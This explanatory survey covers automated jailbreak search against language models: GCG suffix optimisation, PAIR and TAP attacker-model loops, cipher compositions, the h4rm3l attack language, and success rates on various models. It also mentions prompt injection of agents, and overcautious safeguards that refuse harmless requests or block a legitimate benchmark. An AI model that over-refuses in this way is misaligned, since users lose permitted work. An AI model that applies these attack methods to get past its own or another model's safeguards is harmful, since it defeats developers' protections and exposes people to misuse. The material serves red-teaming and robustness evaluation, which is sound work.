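# Which Kinds of Jailbreak Automated Search Can Find

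## Jailbreaks and how automated search looks for them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. People found the early ones by trial and error, such as by asking a chatbot to play a character or to answer in a cipher. Since 2023, programs have taken over much of this work. An automated search generates an attack, tries it on a target model, scores the reply, and then generates another attack. Developers and outside testers use these searches to estimate how well a model resists misuse.

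The estimate covers only the attacks that the search can find, so a clean test result doesn't show that the model resists other kinds of jailbreak. A developer who tests a model with a program that misspells words will learn how the model handles misspelled requests, but not how it responds to a user who invents a story in which an innocent word stands for a forbidden one. *Against The Achilles’ Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers on attacks and defences, concluded that automated search covers more ground than human invention but often produces less diverse attacks.

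### Refusals, filters and the success rate

After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, including harmful text. Developers then train it to refuse unsafe requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they use examples of unsafe requests paired with refusals to adjust the model's parameters until it refuses such requests. Lin and colleagues cite a case in which an extra 3% of such examples made a Llama model notably safer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers replace most of the human raters with a model that applies a written list of rules. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in this training, and a model trained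 too heavily for harmlessness may refuse to explain how to "kill" a stuck computer program.

Filters are separate from the model, unlike refusal training, which changes the model itself. An input filter checks the request before the model receives it, using either a trained classifier or a measure of how improbable the text is, which catches gibberish. An output filter checks the reply and can replace it with a refusal. Llama Guard, an open model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, is often used for this. Filters can also block legitimate work. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests how well models break ciphers, has no results for GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the safeguards on both blocked the evaluation. Many jailbreak studies test models without the filters used in deployed products, so their results can overstate what an ordinary user would achieve.

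The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack gets a reply that a judge rates harmful. If $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the test requests and $A(h_i)$ is the prompt that the attack makes out of request $h_i$, then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{the reply to } A(h_i) \text{ is harmful and answers } h_i].$$

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, define a successful attack as one where the reply both breaks the rules and gives the attacker what the request asked for, since a reply can do the first without the second. The measured success rate also depends on the judge, and judges make mistakes. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), one attack on one small model scores 93.3% under a rule that checks how replies begin and 62.6% when GPT-4o assesses them.

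### The four parts of a search

Lin and colleagues compare automated attacks to a program that explores a graph. Such a program has a state space (every state it could visit), a search operation (how it moves from one state to the next) and a search goal (how it recognises a target state). In a jailbreak search, these correspond to the candidates, the operators and the score. A budget belongs on the list too, because every real search stops after some number of queries or amount of computing.

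Suppose a model has learned to refuse requests for plum jam recipes. A simple search might consider every version of the request in which digits replace some of the letters. Its operator changes one character, its score is 1 if the reply contains a recipe and 0 otherwise, and its budget is a thousand queries. Even with a billion queries, this search could not produce a short story about a jam-maker, because no such story is among its candidates. If the operator were instead a language model that rewrites the whole message, the search could also produce stories, with the same score and budget.

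Published searches differ in what they vary and how they measure success. Some vary the whole prompt, and others vary only a suffix after the request. Some score the reply directly for harm, and others use a proxy that is easier to measure and tends to accompany success. Using a proxy speeds up the search but also narrows it.

### Searching over tokens: GCG

The best-known suffix search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Each candidate suffix is a string of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes, added after an unchanged request. Because any token can go in any position, even ten positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow about $10^{45}$ suffixes, nearly all of them gibberish.

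The score is a proxy. GCG does not wait for a full harmful answer but measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with a fixed affirmative phrase. If $x$ is the whole prompt and $y^*$ the desired opening, the search tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x).$$

The reasoning is that a model that begins by agreeing will usually continue to comply. Zou and colleagues made the opening restate the request because a suffix that changed the subject to a joke would otherwise score just as well. This does not always keep the model on topic. When *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) applied GCG to two Qwen2.5 models, the models complied but wrote about Marvel characters and fitness tips.

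GCG's operator swaps one token for another. Trying every possible swap would take too long, so the program uses the gradient of the loss to estimate roughly how much each substitution at each position would help. It shortlists the most promising tokens for every position, draws a random sample of single swaps from the shortlists, runs each resulting prompt through the model to get its exact loss, and keeps the best. It then repeats the process from that prompt. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, chose one position in advance and tried replacements only there. Although this difference seems small, AutoPrompt got the model to produce the exact target text in 25% of cases, compared with 88% for GCG.

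In 2023, GCG produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours in Vicuna, an open model. Computing gradients requires a model's weights, which OpenAI had not released for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Zou and colleagues therefore optimised single suffixes against several open models at once, then tried them on other models. The suffixes succeeded on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on only 2.1% of those to Claude.

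This route mostly fails on newer models. Chen and colleagues measured a 58% success rate for GCG on Vicuna-7B but only 3 to 4% on Llama 3.1 and two Qwen models. They also measured 45% on DeepSeek-R1, but all 19 attacks they ran on that model scored between 38% and 72%, which suggests that it refused little to begin with. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) reports 0% for GCG on Qwen3-4B with requests from a standard test set, no better than random suffixes. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports 4.0% on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and attributes such results to model size, arguing that larger models have a rougher loss landscape for the optimiser to descend. But size does not easily explain the 0% on Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, and better refusal training seems at least as likely a cause.

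Transfer to closed models has weakened as well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studies a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. GCG hijacked agents built on small open models fairly often (24.1% of the time for Qwen3-4B), but the strings it found did not transfer to GPT-5. Work on the algorithm continues, and some of it is automated. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent writes and tests new optimisers of the GCG type, so it is searching for better attack programs.

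### Searching with an attacker model: PAIR and TAP

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR. A second language model, the attacker model, writes the attacks, so the candidates are whole messages in ordinary language. The attacker model could in principle write anything, but its instructions steer it towards logical argument, appeals to authority and role play.

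In each round of PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it does not, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, comments on what went wrong, and writes a new version. This rewriting step is the operator, and it needs no access to the target's weights. In the main experiments, PAIR used at most 90 queries per request, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. With that budget, its success rate in 2023 varied widely by target, from 88% of requests on Vicuna, 73% on Gemini Pro and 48% on GPT-4 to only 4% on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2.

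PAIR runs several lines of revision in parallel, but none of them branch. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) adds branching and pruning in a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). At each step, TAP prompts the attacker model for several variations, discards those that an evaluator model rates as unlikely to work, sends the rest to the target, and keeps the highest-scoring prompts as starting points for the next round. TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. In tests on GPT-4 Turbo, removing branching cut the success rate from 84% to 48%. Removing pruning kept the rate within 12 percentage points of the full method's but nearly doubled the number of queries. TAP's success rate also stayed high on models protected by Llama Guard.

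TAP improved on PAIR by searching the same kind of candidate prompts more effectively. A search may therefore fail because of how it explores candidates, even if it could have written a prompt that works.

More recent measurements are lower and less consistent. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran TAP on 7,826 harmful requests against three recent Anthropic models and counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed. His results appear below with some from *TeleAI-Safety*.

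| Target | PAIR | TAP | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14% | 56% | Chen and colleagues |
| OpenAI o1 | 52% | 10% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 | 61% | 12% | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.7% (partial run) | 8.5% | Franco |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.7% (partial run) | 5.0% | Franco |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not run | 8.8% | Franco |

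The two studies used different requests and judges, so their results are mainly comparable within each study. In Chen and colleagues' results, PAIR did far better than TAP on o1 and Gemini 2.5 but far worse on GPT-5, which is odd because PAIR is roughly TAP with a single branch. How a search is configured evidently matters a good deal, and a low score for one search is weak evidence that a similar one would fail.

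In Franco's tests, Fable 5 returned an empty reply to almost half of the attempts, which can never count as harmful. Among the attempts that drew an answer, TAP succeeded at similar rates on all three models (10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1). He used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, and he did not reproduce the deployed products' filters.

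Franco also tried fixed disguises, such as encodings, ciphers and stock role-play templates. Nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Some of the gap between these disguises and TAP must come from the content of the attacks, not just from TAP's ability to adapt to refusals. A method that rewrites each request persuasively, once and without feedback, succeeded 3.0% of the time on Opus 4.8, compared with 0.17% for the fixed disguises.

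Attacker-model searches can still succeed against recent models. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), TAP succeeds 96% of the time on Meta's Llama Scout, with about 25 trials per goal. Searches that spread an attack over several turns of conversation also do better on some strong models. *MT-JailBench* (2026) reports success rates of 25 to 39% on GPT-5 and 40 to 64% on Gemini 3 Pro.

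### What counts as a kind of attack

An attack class is a set of jailbreaks that work for the same reason. Two GCG suffixes may have no tokens in common and still be in the same class, because both make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A request in Morse code and a request framed as a bedtime story belong to different classes, even if they ask for the same thing.

Jailbreak taxonomies differ in how many classes they have and where they place the same attack. Lin and colleagues sort attacks into four broad groups by the model ability they exploit, while *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into seven by the prompt's mechanism. Payload splitting, for example, breaks a request into harmless-looking fragments for the model to reassemble. Lin and colleagues class it as a simulated scenario, alongside nested fictions, while *Guarding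 the Guardrails* puts it under cognitive overload, with distraction and very long prompts.

The largest count so far comes from Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), who used a language model in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* to extract every mention of an attack from 932 papers. They got 6,366 mentions, which they reduced to 2,521 groups by merging duplicates and aliases. Much of the excess came from different names for the same attack, and GCG alone appeared under 29 names across 376 papers. Only 1,350 of the groups are jailbreaks, and the rest include prompt injection, data theft and attacks that slow a service down. They sorted the 2,521 groups into 507 types, and those types into a grid of 24 cells defined by the attacker's aim and the defence that the attack gets around. The share of known attacks that a search covers can therefore vary greatly depending on whether it is calculated from the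 24 cells, the 507 types or the 2,521 groups.

The sorting is also inexact. Human checkers agreed with the language model on 92% of a sample of 200 classifications, but two people sorting the same attacks agreed on the grid cell only 86% of the time. The corpus comes from one company's database and leans heavily towards 2026. Sixty of the taxonomy's types are catch-alls that each hold ten or more distinct techniques, so a search could count as covering such a type with one technique while missing the others.

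Iyer and colleagues classify GCG as a method for generating attacks and the gibberish suffix it produces as an attack, a distinction that much of the literature blurs. It matters because methods and classes of attack do not match one to one. TAP's attacker model may write a role play for one request and a false appeal to authority for the next, and a person can write either without software.

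## What it means for a search to reach an attack

A developer who reports that a test program "covers" role-play attacks could mean that the program can produce a role play, that its steps can lead to one from where it starts, or that it will probably produce one before its budget runs out. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and people often wrongly treat evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one.

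### Expressible, reachable and findable

An attack is *expressible* if it is one of the candidates in the attack space. It is *reachable* if the operators can produce it from the starting candidates in any number of steps. It is *findable* if the search is likely to reach it within its budget. In Lin and colleagues' graph comparison, expressibility depends only on which states exist, while reachability also depends on how the program moves between them. Findability depends on the score and the budget as well.

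Let $S$ be the attack space and $R$ the set of candidates that the operators can produce from the starting ones. An attack class $C$ is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{expressible if } & C \cap S \neq \emptyset,\\
\text{reachable if } & C \cap R \neq \emptyset,\\
\text{findable if } & \Pr[\text{the search tries a member of } C \text{ within } B \text{ queries}] \ge \theta,
\end{aligned}$$

where $B$ is the budget and $\theta$ is whatever probability the tester counts as likely, such as 90%. Every findable class is reachable and every reachable class is expressible, but neither implication runs the other way.

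Suppose a model refuses to answer "how do i make plum jam", which is 22 characters long with its spaces. Let the attack space be every 22-character string of lower-case letters and spaces, about $3 \times 10^{31}$ strings. If the only operator swaps two characters, the search can reach only the request's anagrams, of which there are about $4 \times 10^{17}$. A prompt that opens with "you are" is expressible, meaning that it is in the attack space, but it is not reachable because the request has no y.

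If the operator can instead change any character into any other, every string in the space is at most 22 steps away, so every expressible string is also reachable. But each step offers 572 possible changes, and if every failed attempt scores zero, the search has no basis for choosing among them. The prompt that opens with "you are" is therefore reachable but not findable, because a thousand queries will almost certainly produce only garbled text.

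A search can also try a working attack and miss it, because a model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, studied small open models that refused all 100 test requests when they always chose the most probable next token. The probability of a harmful reply was still 21% for one Mistral model, against 0.4% for two Qwen models. Kapoor and colleagues call this probability "harmful reachability", but it describes how a model replies to a prompt, not whether a search can find that prompt.

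### Does a search over text contain every jailbreak?

Since jailbreaks are text, it can seem that a search over text must cover them all. The argument is short:

1. Every single-prompt jailbreak is a string.
2. A search over all strings contains every string.
3. So a search over all strings contains every single-prompt jailbreak.

Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim in *h4rm3l* about their language for writing attacks as short programs. They argue that it can represent all black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send prompts to the model, because it can represent all string transformations.

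The argument is valid, and its conclusion is true of attacks that consist of a single text message, but many attacks don't take that form. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, divides a model's input into layers: standing instructions from the developer, earlier turns of conversation, the user's message, the output of tools, and follow-up messages. An attacker with access to the programming interface can often fill in several of these, for instance by inventing an earlier conversation. All the layers could be written out as a single string, but a search that varies only the user's message would not include that string. Models that accept images and sound can also receive attacks that contain no readable text.

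The argument covers only single prompts, so it also excludes attacks over several turns. If the attacker chooses each message after seeing the last reply, the attack is a policy, a rule that maps the conversation so far to the next message. Suppose the attacker has ten possible messages at each of three turns, and sorts each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. If all three messages are chosen in advance, there are $10^3$ possible scripts. A policy must specify an opening message, a second message for each of the three possible replies, and a third for each of the nine possible pairs of replies. With ten options for each of these 13 messages, there are $10^{13}$ policies.

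If a model always gives the same reply to the same input, then for any one request some fixed script would do exactly what a given policy does. But the attacker can't write that script without knowing the replies in advance, and the script may fail on the next request. Software for running adaptive attacks therefore has to manage more than prompts and scores. *AJAR* (2026), a framework for these attacks, lists branching histories, failed trajectories and selective rewrites as things to manage.

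A policy is code, and code is a string, so the all-strings argument does cover policies, but the search then has to range over programs instead of prompts. Some systems do this. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI agent edits the code that builds the attacks, so it can add a new stage or choose a different method for each target. Adjusting a fixed set of parameters cannot produce such changes.

Other attacks involve no special prompt. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing, or alter its internal activations while it runs. Doumbouya and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak excludes such methods, as does any definition that treats a jailbreak as an input. These attacks still matter to a developer who plans to release a model's weights, because even an exhaustive search over prompts would provide no evidence about them.

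The second premise is true, but it describes a search that nobody runs. GCG keeps the request unchanged and varies only a suffix, so it can't find a prompt that leaves the request out. A search that applies ciphers and a search that writes stories both output strings, but that doesn't mean the ciphers can produce the stories. "Surface text suffices" is true if it means that every prompt is made of characters, but false if it means that rules for rewriting characters can turn a request into any prompt.

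Even when a space does contain an attack, the search may have little chance of finding it. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 make

$$(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$$

strings. A program that had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about $4 \times 10^{-74}$ of the total. For strings of 50 tokens the number is $10^{250}$, as Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, point out in a study of prompt injection.

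The difficulty of finding an attack depends on how common successful attacks are and how well the score guides the search towards them, not on the size of the space alone. If one string in a thousand worked, blind sampling would need about a thousand tries on average, whatever the size of the space. GCG found working suffixes in enormous spaces because it could use its loss to identify substitutions that helped. Damianakis and Psounis provide some evidence on how common successful attacks are. Only about 2% of the distinct entries in two public prompt-injection competitions achieved their goal. Those entries were deliberate attempts, so the share among random strings must be far smaller.

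Damianakis and Psounis also expect successful attacks to lie in clusters. They think a search can move between attacks that share a strategy by paraphrasing, but that small changes will rarely take it from one strategy to another. They have tested this only indirectly. They grouped attack texts by similarity, using an encoder instructed to focus on how each text was built, and the groups' agreement with their own classification was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. Attacks built the same way therefore tend to resemble one another, but the experiment did not include a search to test whether it could move from one cluster to another.

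### Three fixed rules and a language model

A small library shows how operators can put an attack out of reach entirely. Take the request "plum jam recipe" and three rules:

- *Reverse* writes the text backwards: "epicer maj mulp".
- *Shift* moves every letter along the alphabet by a chosen number of places: "qmvn kbn sfdjqf" for one place.
- *Split* puts line breaks between characters, at most one in each gap.

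The search may apply these rules in any order and any number of times, but many sequences give the same result. Reversing twice restores the original, and there are only 26 different shifts, so these two rules give $2 \times 26 = 52$ versions. The request has 15 characters and therefore 14 gaps, each with or without a line break, which gives $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ ways to split each version. The total is $52 \times 16{,}384 = 851{,}968$ distinct results, few enough for a well-funded tester to try them all.

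The request has 13 letters, and no rule changes the number of letters, so every composition of the rules produces a string of 13 letters, with no added sentences. A bedtime story about a jam-maker is longer than that, so it is outside the search space. So is any other attack that needs added context, including meaning displacement, which uses context to make a harmless word stand for a forbidden one. The search cannot reach these attacks by composing more rules or using a larger budget.

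Now add a fourth operator, a language model that rewrites the whole message. A language model builds text one token at a time, so the probability of a text $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ given an instruction $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

In the standard design, every token has a probability above zero at every step, so the product of these probabilities is above zero for every text up to the length limit. The search space then contains every possible single-message jailbreak within that limit, along with every other text, and the search can reach any of them in one step. Expressibility and reachability become trivial and no longer distinguish a good search from a hopeless one.

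Even if a search can produce an attack, it may not find it in practice. If each token of a particular 100-token story has a probability of one in ten, the model will write that exact story about once in $10^{100}$ attempts. But a tester usually needs only one of the vast number of possible jam-maker stories, so their combined probability is what matters, and it depends heavily on the instruction. An attacker model told to write stories will produce one nearly every time, while the same model told to rephrase a question politely may never do so in a realistic number of attempts. PAIR's attacker model could write anything, but its instructions steer it towards a few approaches and so affect which attacks it is likely to find.

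The claim that every text has some probability also fails in many real systems. To avoid incoherent output, they often sample only from the most probable tokens at each step, which sets the probability of all the others to exactly zero. Kapoor and colleagues derive a bound on this kind of truncation for model replies, and the same arithmetic applies to an attacker model. If the system keeps at least a share $\alpha$ of the probability at each step, the texts of $L$ tokens that it can still generate are guaranteed to hold only $\alpha^L$ of the original probability. With $\alpha = 0.95$, that is 36% for 20 tokens and 0.6% for 100. An unusual attack is more likely than an ordinary one to contain a token that truncation removes.

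In practice, adaptive attacker models produce only a limited range of the text they could write. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that earlier systems of this kind found a semantically narrow range of successful attacks and are not guaranteed to cover the known combinations of requests, tactics and styles in a reasonable time.

### A library of invertible encodings

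A real library close to the three-rule example comes from Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*. It contains 20 rules, including ciphers, Morse code, several kinds of reversal, and a rule that turns each word into a palindrome, so that "jam" becomes "jammaj". Each is invertible: for a rule $f$ there is another rule $f^{-1}$ such that $f^{-1}(f(s)) = s$, apart from small losses such as capitalisation. A sequence of rules can then be undone in reverse order,

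$$g(s) = f_3(f_2(f_1(s))), \qquad g^{-1}(s') = f_1^{-1}(f_2^{-1}(f_3^{-1}(s'))),$$

which lets a program decode the target's replies without human help. Sequences of two or three different rules number 7,220, although Huang rules out some orders that make no sense.

An encoded request is useless if the target can't decode it, so Huang's program adds an explanation of the encoding and some harmless examples. These prompts therefore contain extra sentences, unlike those in the toy library. But the sentences concern the encoding and don't change with the request, so Huang's space still contains no prompts with a story fitted to the request.

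Stories are missing because the library has no rule that adds them. Such a rule could still be invertible. If it placed the same bedtime story before every request, a program could undo it by deleting the story.

Within this narrow space, random sampling worked well against the models of 2024. The program tried 25 random compositions for each of 320 harmful requests and counted a success if any worked. The success rate was 83.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 91.2% on Claude 3 Opus and 88.1% on GPT-4o. It was much lower with only one random composition per request. Trying each of the 20 rules once, without composing them, gave results similar to those of the 25 compositions, so most of the benefit came from making many different attempts.

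Some of that benefit may also come from judge errors. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe replies, independently each time, 25 attempts would produce at least one false success on about 40% of requests. The exact rates are less reliable than the finding that different encodings succeed on different requests.

Untailored encodings of this kind do much worse on recent models, as Franco's tests of fixed disguises showed. Yet skilled attackers still use fixed rules. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen use ciphers, and a program can apply all 28 without calling a language model. Rules and templates can therefore express attacks that interest experts today, but experts had to choose the templates and combine the parts.

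Composing rules also adds candidates much faster than it adds working attacks. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple transformations, some of which paraphrase or add a fictional frame, on 520 requests and three models. The study checked whether both changes survived in the final prompt and whether the pair beat each transformation used alone. Most pairs did not. Sometimes one change erased or disrupted the other, as when a paraphrase undoes the wording of an earlier step. Timm and colleagues allow at most one encoding per attack, because chained encodings tend to produce text that the target model can't read.

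### h4rm3l, a language for composing attacks

h4rm3l extends the idea of composition well beyond encodings. An attack in this language is a short Python program that chains primitives, or basic operations, each of which takes a string and returns another. The program is separate from any particular request, and Doumbouya and colleagues search for programs with a high attack success rate across many requests.

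The program turns a request into one prompt, and the judge assesses one reply, so the language can't represent a conversation in which the attacker responds to refusals. The claim that it can represent all black-box attacks therefore holds only for single-prompt attacks.

The main experiments used 33 primitives, which differ greatly in what they can do.

| Kind of primitive | Number | Effect on the request |
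|---|---|---|
| Character and word rules | 8 | Encode, delete, split or interleave text without regard to its meaning |
| Templates | 20 | Add text that does not depend on the request |
| Calls to a language model | 4 | Translate the request, replace its words with rarer synonyms, or reword it persuasively (two versions) |
| General code | 1 | Runs any Python function, which may call a language model |

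The 28 rules and templates can express more than the toy library. One template accepts any text before and after the request, so it can add a bedtime story. But the same program must work for many requests, and this template would add the same story to all of them. To write about a jam-maker when the request concerns jam and a beekeeper when it concerns honey, the program has to adapt its text to the request. The four primitives that call a model can do this, but only within their assigned tasks, such as translation.

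The general code primitive makes h4rm3l complete as a language because it can run any computation that turns one string into another, even without calling a model. In principle, a programmer could include a table of stories, one for each request, or write an entire language model in Python. In practice, a program that needs a story to fit the request would call a model to write it, which takes a single line. Being able to call a model makes many more of the attacks that h4rm3l can express practical to find.

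A search space can contain an attack that the search would be very unlikely to discover. For example, one of h4rm3l's templates appends gibberish suffixes that Zou and colleagues had already found with GCG. h4rm3l's search has no access to gradients, so it would be very unlikely to find such a suffix itself, but it can use one because a person put it in the library.

In each round of h4rm3l's search, an auxiliary language model receives some of the programs found so far and proposes 20 new ones. The search tests each valid proposal on five harmful requests and adds those that score above average to the pool of examples. The most efficient version favours high-scoring examples but sometimes picks weaker ones, especially in early rounds. Across six target models, h4rm3l produced 15,891 new attacks, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40%. On 50 test requests, the best attacks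 had success rates of 94% on GPT-4o, 90% on Llama 3 70B and 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet. Before the Claude result was measured, Anthropic had noticed the harmful traffic and added filters to the researchers' account.

A search may struggle to find attacks that it can express. Doumbouya and colleagues removed every primitive except general code and the template that accepts any text, and rewrote the starting examples using those two. General code can do whatever the removed primitives did, so the attack space stayed the same in principle, but the search became much worse. With the full library, the 20 best attacks on GPT-4o had an average success rate above 80% by the tenth round. With only the two general primitives, the average was still below 70% after 80 rounds.

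The gap was wider when Doumbouya and colleagues tested the ten best attacks from each version on the 50 requests. Attacks from the full library succeeded on 68 to 92% of the requests, and those from the reduced library mostly on 16 to 42%. The scores during the search had been too high, as one would expect when each program is tested on only five requests. A program that works 40% of the time will succeed on all five about once in a hundred tests, so 2,000 such programs would produce about 20 perfect scores by luck. The judge also made errors, agreeing with the human consensus on 78% of a sample of replies.

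These errors affect the exact rates more than the comparison, since both versions used the same judge and the same number of requests. The most likely explanation is that a named primitive, such as one for persuasive rewording, lets the auxiliary model apply an idea in one step instead of writing it out in code. Doumbouya and colleagues suspect that even the names matter. They called their general template a role-playing primitive, and they think a neutral name might have led the model to worse attacks, although they did not test this. Renaming the primitive would not change the attack space or what the operators can do.

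In h4rm3l, attacks that combined more primitives generally had higher success rates, which seems to contradict what Bugnot and colleagues found. But they tried every pair, whereas h4rm3l's auxiliary model used earlier successes to propose combinations. Combining primitives can help a search that can choose which ones to combine, even if the average combination is no improvement.

### Random and expert choices from one library

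Timm and colleagues ran a larger test on more recent models. Their library has 67 primitives: 23 ways of presenting a harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 transformations of text or media, and 6 follow-up messages. Even with restrictions on how these combine, they allow over $10^8$ possible attacks. In the summer of 2026, the team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had picked from the same library. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five areas, such as explosives or cyberattacks.

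| Target | Universal attacks among 1,000 random choices | Universal attacks among 500 expert choices |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Both columns use the same library, so the random search could have produced every attack the expert chose. The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On these two models, random attacks and the expert's attacks did well in nearly the same areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert's attacks did not expose new kinds of weakness. The expert knew which primitives tend to work and left out those that don't.

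The failure to find any universal attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence that such attacks are rare in this library, but weaker evidence that none exist. A thousand failed random attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, or some 300,000 universal attacks in a space of $10^8$. An expert's 500 failed attempts make a number that high less plausible, since the same expert succeeded so often elsewhere. Neither set of attempts covers attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because Timm and colleagues excluded those from the library.

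## Attacks that depend on what words mean

Some jailbreaks work through their meaning. They might tell a story that gives the model a reason to answer, or set up a context that gives an innocent word a new sense. A cipher, by contrast, rewrites a request without regard to its meaning. Researchers usually call jailbreaks that work through meaning semantic attacks, but they disagree about which attacks the label covers. Whether a program of fixed rules can produce semantic attacks depends partly on the definition.

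### Two definitions of a semantic attack

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call a jailbreak semantic if it meets two conditions. The prompt must be fluent, with a perplexity in the range of ordinary text, and it must contain no short run of tokens whose removal would disable the attack. Perplexity measures how improbable a text $x$ of $n$ tokens is under a language model:

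$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model's prediction of each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 1,000 equally likely tokens.

Nearly 90% of the strings GCG produces have a perplexity above 1,000, so they don't read like ordinary prose. Deleting the suffix leaves the plain request, which the model refuses. A role play usually reads like ordinary prose and keeps most of its fiction when any one sentence is deleted.

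Pratap and colleagues chose these conditions because several defences assume the opposite. One defence changes random characters in ten copies of the prompt, to try to break a fragile suffix, and takes a majority vote on the replies. Another deletes text from the end of the prompt and checks whether the rest is harmful. A third, a perplexity filter, blocks improbable text. They tested 100 semantic prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open models. The perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds. The average success rate was 13.16% with the deletion defence, however much text it deleted, and 13.33% with no defence.

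Those averages depend almost entirely on two models, since the other four refused all 100 prompts even without a defence. The results also vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to the defences. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, complied with 24% of the prompts when undefended and 11% with the perplexity filter, although the filter blocked nothing. Its rate rose from 24% undefended to 38% with the character-changing defence, and Pratap and colleagues blame the defence. But a 14-point rise means little when the rate fell 13 points with a filter that blocked nothing. The results give little reason to think these defences help against semantic attacks, and they are weak evidence that any of them does harm.

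The definition also works better for prompts than for methods. Pratap and colleagues list PAIR with GCG as a token-level attack, but PAIR's attacker model writes whole messages in ordinary language, and many of those messages would count as semantic under the study's conditions.

An older scheme sorts attacks by the level of language that they manipulate. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, borrow five levels from linguistics:

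- *Orthographic* techniques change the script or encoding, as a cipher does.
- *Lexical* techniques rely on particular words or strings, such as a GCG suffix.
- *Morpho-syntactic* techniques exploit sentence structure, for instance by leaving a sentence for the model to finish.
- *Semantic* techniques exploit the model's ability to parse meaning, for instance by giving it misleading examples of a task.
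- *Pragmatic* techniques rely on meaning beyond the literal text, as role play and persuasion do.

Much of what Pratap and colleagues call semantic is therefore pragmatic in this scheme. Rao and colleagues also concede that meaning matters in an encoded request, since the model has to understand the decoded text. They reserve the semantic label for attacks in which meaning plays "the most pivotal role", so whoever classifies an attack has to judge how pivotal meaning is.

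### Ciphers, translations and requests written as code

A few lines of code can turn "plum jam recipe" into "qmvn kbn sfdjqf" without any information about jam. The result fails Pratap and colleagues' first condition because it is not fluent. It meets their second because it has no short removable part, and deleting a few letters leaves the rest of the request in cipher. The attack works only if the target model can recover the meaning.

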